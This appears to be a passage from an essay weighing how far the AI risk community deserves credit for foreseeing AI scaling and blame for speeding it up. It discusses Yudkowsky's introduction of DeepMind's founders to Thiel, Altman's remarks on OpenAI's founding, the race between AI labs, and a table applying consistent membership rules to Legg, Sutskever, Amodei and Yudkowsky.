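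Some of the tournament's longer-range forecasts can be checked in 2030. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists, and the experts gave 9%. If he has, it would reflect very badly on the superforecasters, but it would only test their forecast of AGI's arrival, not of its effects.

### How much more trust

The success of scaling does strengthen the warnings in one way, regardless of who foresaw it. For years, people usually ignored them for the reason Feigenbaum gave in 2015, that human-level AI was too far away to matter. That reason no longer holds, so anyone who dismissed the warnings only because of it should reconsider them.

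Foresight about scaling can justify a second look at someone's warnings about risk without justifying belief in them. The people who warn also disagree too much for a reader to trust them as a group. Amodei's estimate of the danger is 25%, Garfinkel's is in single digits, and Yudkowsky thinks disaster is nearly certain if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Their records on scaling could at most help a reader choose between them, and this would count against Yudkowsky, who has the weakest record on neural networks and the most extreme warning. His arguments about control may still be right, but his record gives no extra reason to accept them.

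### The money for DeepMind and the idea for OpenAI

If the scaling pioneers belong to the AI risk community, their companies do too, and the community has to accept part of the blame for speeding up a technology it considers deadly. The evidence of the community's influence is fairly good, especially for DeepMind.

According to the New Statesman, Peter Thiel, an investor who had made a fortune from PayPal and Facebook, was an early funder of Yudkowsky's institute. Legg and Hassabis, who spoke at the institute's 2010 Singularity Summit, met Thiel at a party at his house. According to Alton's *The end is nigh*, Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder. Thiel invested in DeepMind that year. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to work on existential risk, invested in two later rounds and ended up with about 1% of it.

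The introduction mattered because few investors in 2010 would fund an attempt to build AGI. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, says that Thiel was comfortable investing partly because the idea was so unfashionable. By late 2012 he had decided that DeepMind was too expensive and too mainstream, and he stopped investing. Google bought the company in 2014, after Facebook had offered more money and Elon Musk had also tried to buy it. The Singularity Institute's circle therefore helped DeepMind when money was hardest to find, but the lack of that help seems more likely to have delayed AGI companies by a few years than to have prevented them.

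Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave Yudkowsky even more credit in February 2023, when he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had got many people, including Altman himself, interested in AGI and had helped DeepMind get funded. Altman also called him "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI, a phrase that Alton quotes, and suggested that he might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for all this.

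Altman was in a position to know why he helped to found OpenAI, so his remark is evidence of Yudkowsky's influence. But he was also teasing Yudkowsky, who wanted companies like OpenAI to stop, and the head of an AI company benefits if a fierce critic shares the responsibility. "More than anyone else" is hard to take literally, given what Sutskever and Amodei did. The claim that Yudkowsky's writing attracted people to AGI is much easier to believe, since Amodei had read some of it by 2005.

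Fear of one AI company also helped to create the next, and three companies whose founders took the danger seriously ended up racing one another. Hassabis hoped that the best researchers would work on a single careful project. In Mallaby's account, as the LessWrong post quotes it, Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board and used what they heard about its plans against Hassabis when OpenAI was founded. Amodei and his colleagues later left OpenAI, partly over safety, and started Anthropic. According to the *Book review*, OpenAI released ChatGPT rather hastily because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch a similar product.

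It is less certain whether the scaling pioneers caused the race. Mallaby leans towards thinking it was inevitable, but the reviewer is unconvinced. Before GPT-3, Nvidia had trained a language model with 8.3 billion parameters and Microsoft one with 17 billion, both for ordinary commercial reasons. Competition would probably have produced something like GPT-3 within a few years anyway. But people who think every extra year of safety research counts would consider losing those few years a serious harm.

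### Credit and blame under one rule

Someone can't fairly count Legg as an AI risk thinker when praising his December 2009 forecast but as an ordinary technologist when discussing the company he founded in 2010. In the table, the same two membership rules apply to both the forecast and the company.

| Person | Claim to foresight | Part in speeding up AI | Publication rule | Strict affiliation rule |
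|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | AGI forecast, 2009 | Co-founded DeepMind, 2010 | The AI risk side gets both | It probably gets neither |
| Sutskever | GPT-3, 2020 | GPT-3, 2020 | It narrowly gets both | It gets neither |
| Amodei | Scaling laws, 2020 | GPT-3, 2020 | It probably gets neither | It probably gets both |
| Yudkowsky | None for language models, by his own account | Helped DeepMind find its first funder, 2010 | It gets only the blame | It gets only the blame |

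For Sutskever and Amodei, credit and blame are hard to separate, because the research that proved them right also made AI more powerful. Yudkowsky clearly belongs to the AI risk community, so the introduction he made to an investor is its least disputed contribution to the history of scaling, which is awkward for the community.

A very loose rule for membership would add bad judgments as well as good ones to the community's record. If giving money to the Singularity Institute makes someone a member, the community can claim Thiel, who had the foresight to back DeepMind in 2010. But it would also have to claim his statement, reported by the New Statesman, that "regulating AI hastens the antichrist". Hassabis spoke at the Summit, but Mallaby writes that he was "never part of the Singularity crowd". A rule loose enough to include him would add DeepMind's success with games, but also its failure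 to appreciate scaling laws in about 2019, which the *Book review* says left it behind for a while.

One could object that credit and blame need different rules, because a forecast is a belief, which depends on what the forecaster thought, while founding a company is an act, which depends on who funded it and who took part. Using two rules is reasonable if a writer chooses both before looking at the results and applies them to everyone, including the researchers at Google and Baidu who sped up AI without worrying about it. But if the second rule's only effect is to remove Legg and Amodei from the group that has just taken credit for them, using it is unreasonable.

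The better defence is that the people who warned opposed what the builders did. The Singularity Institute thought that AGI without a theory of safety would be a disaster, and Legg argued with Yudkowsky about this before founding DeepMind. Someone who describes a dangerous technology in order to warn people is not to blame in the same way as someone who uses that description to build it.

That defence works well for most people who wrote about AI risk and never helped a laboratory. It works less well for Yudkowsky, because he also introduced founders to an investor. Even the warnings had a foreseeable side effect, because a writer who explains why AGI would be dangerous has to explain how powerful it would be, and an ambitious reader may be drawn to the power and ignore the danger. Altman's remark suggests that this happened.

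Legg and Amodei can't use the defence, since they were the builders. Their defence is that someone was going to build powerful AI and it was better for careful people to be among the first. In 1939, Leo Szilard, whose secrecy Amodei admired, reasoned similarly when he urged the United States to start work on an atomic bomb for fear that Germany would build one. In 1945 he petitioned against using it on Japanese cities. Historians usually credit him with seeing the possibility early and hold him partly responsible for the weapon. His later opposition affects how they judge his character, but doesn't remove the credit or the responsibility.

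People who helped create a danger can still describe it accurately, and may know more about it for having helped. But their share of the blame counts against trusting their plans for dealing with it. In 2011 Legg worried that AI might lead to an arms race. He had already co-founded DeepMind, which Musk and Altman later set out to rival.
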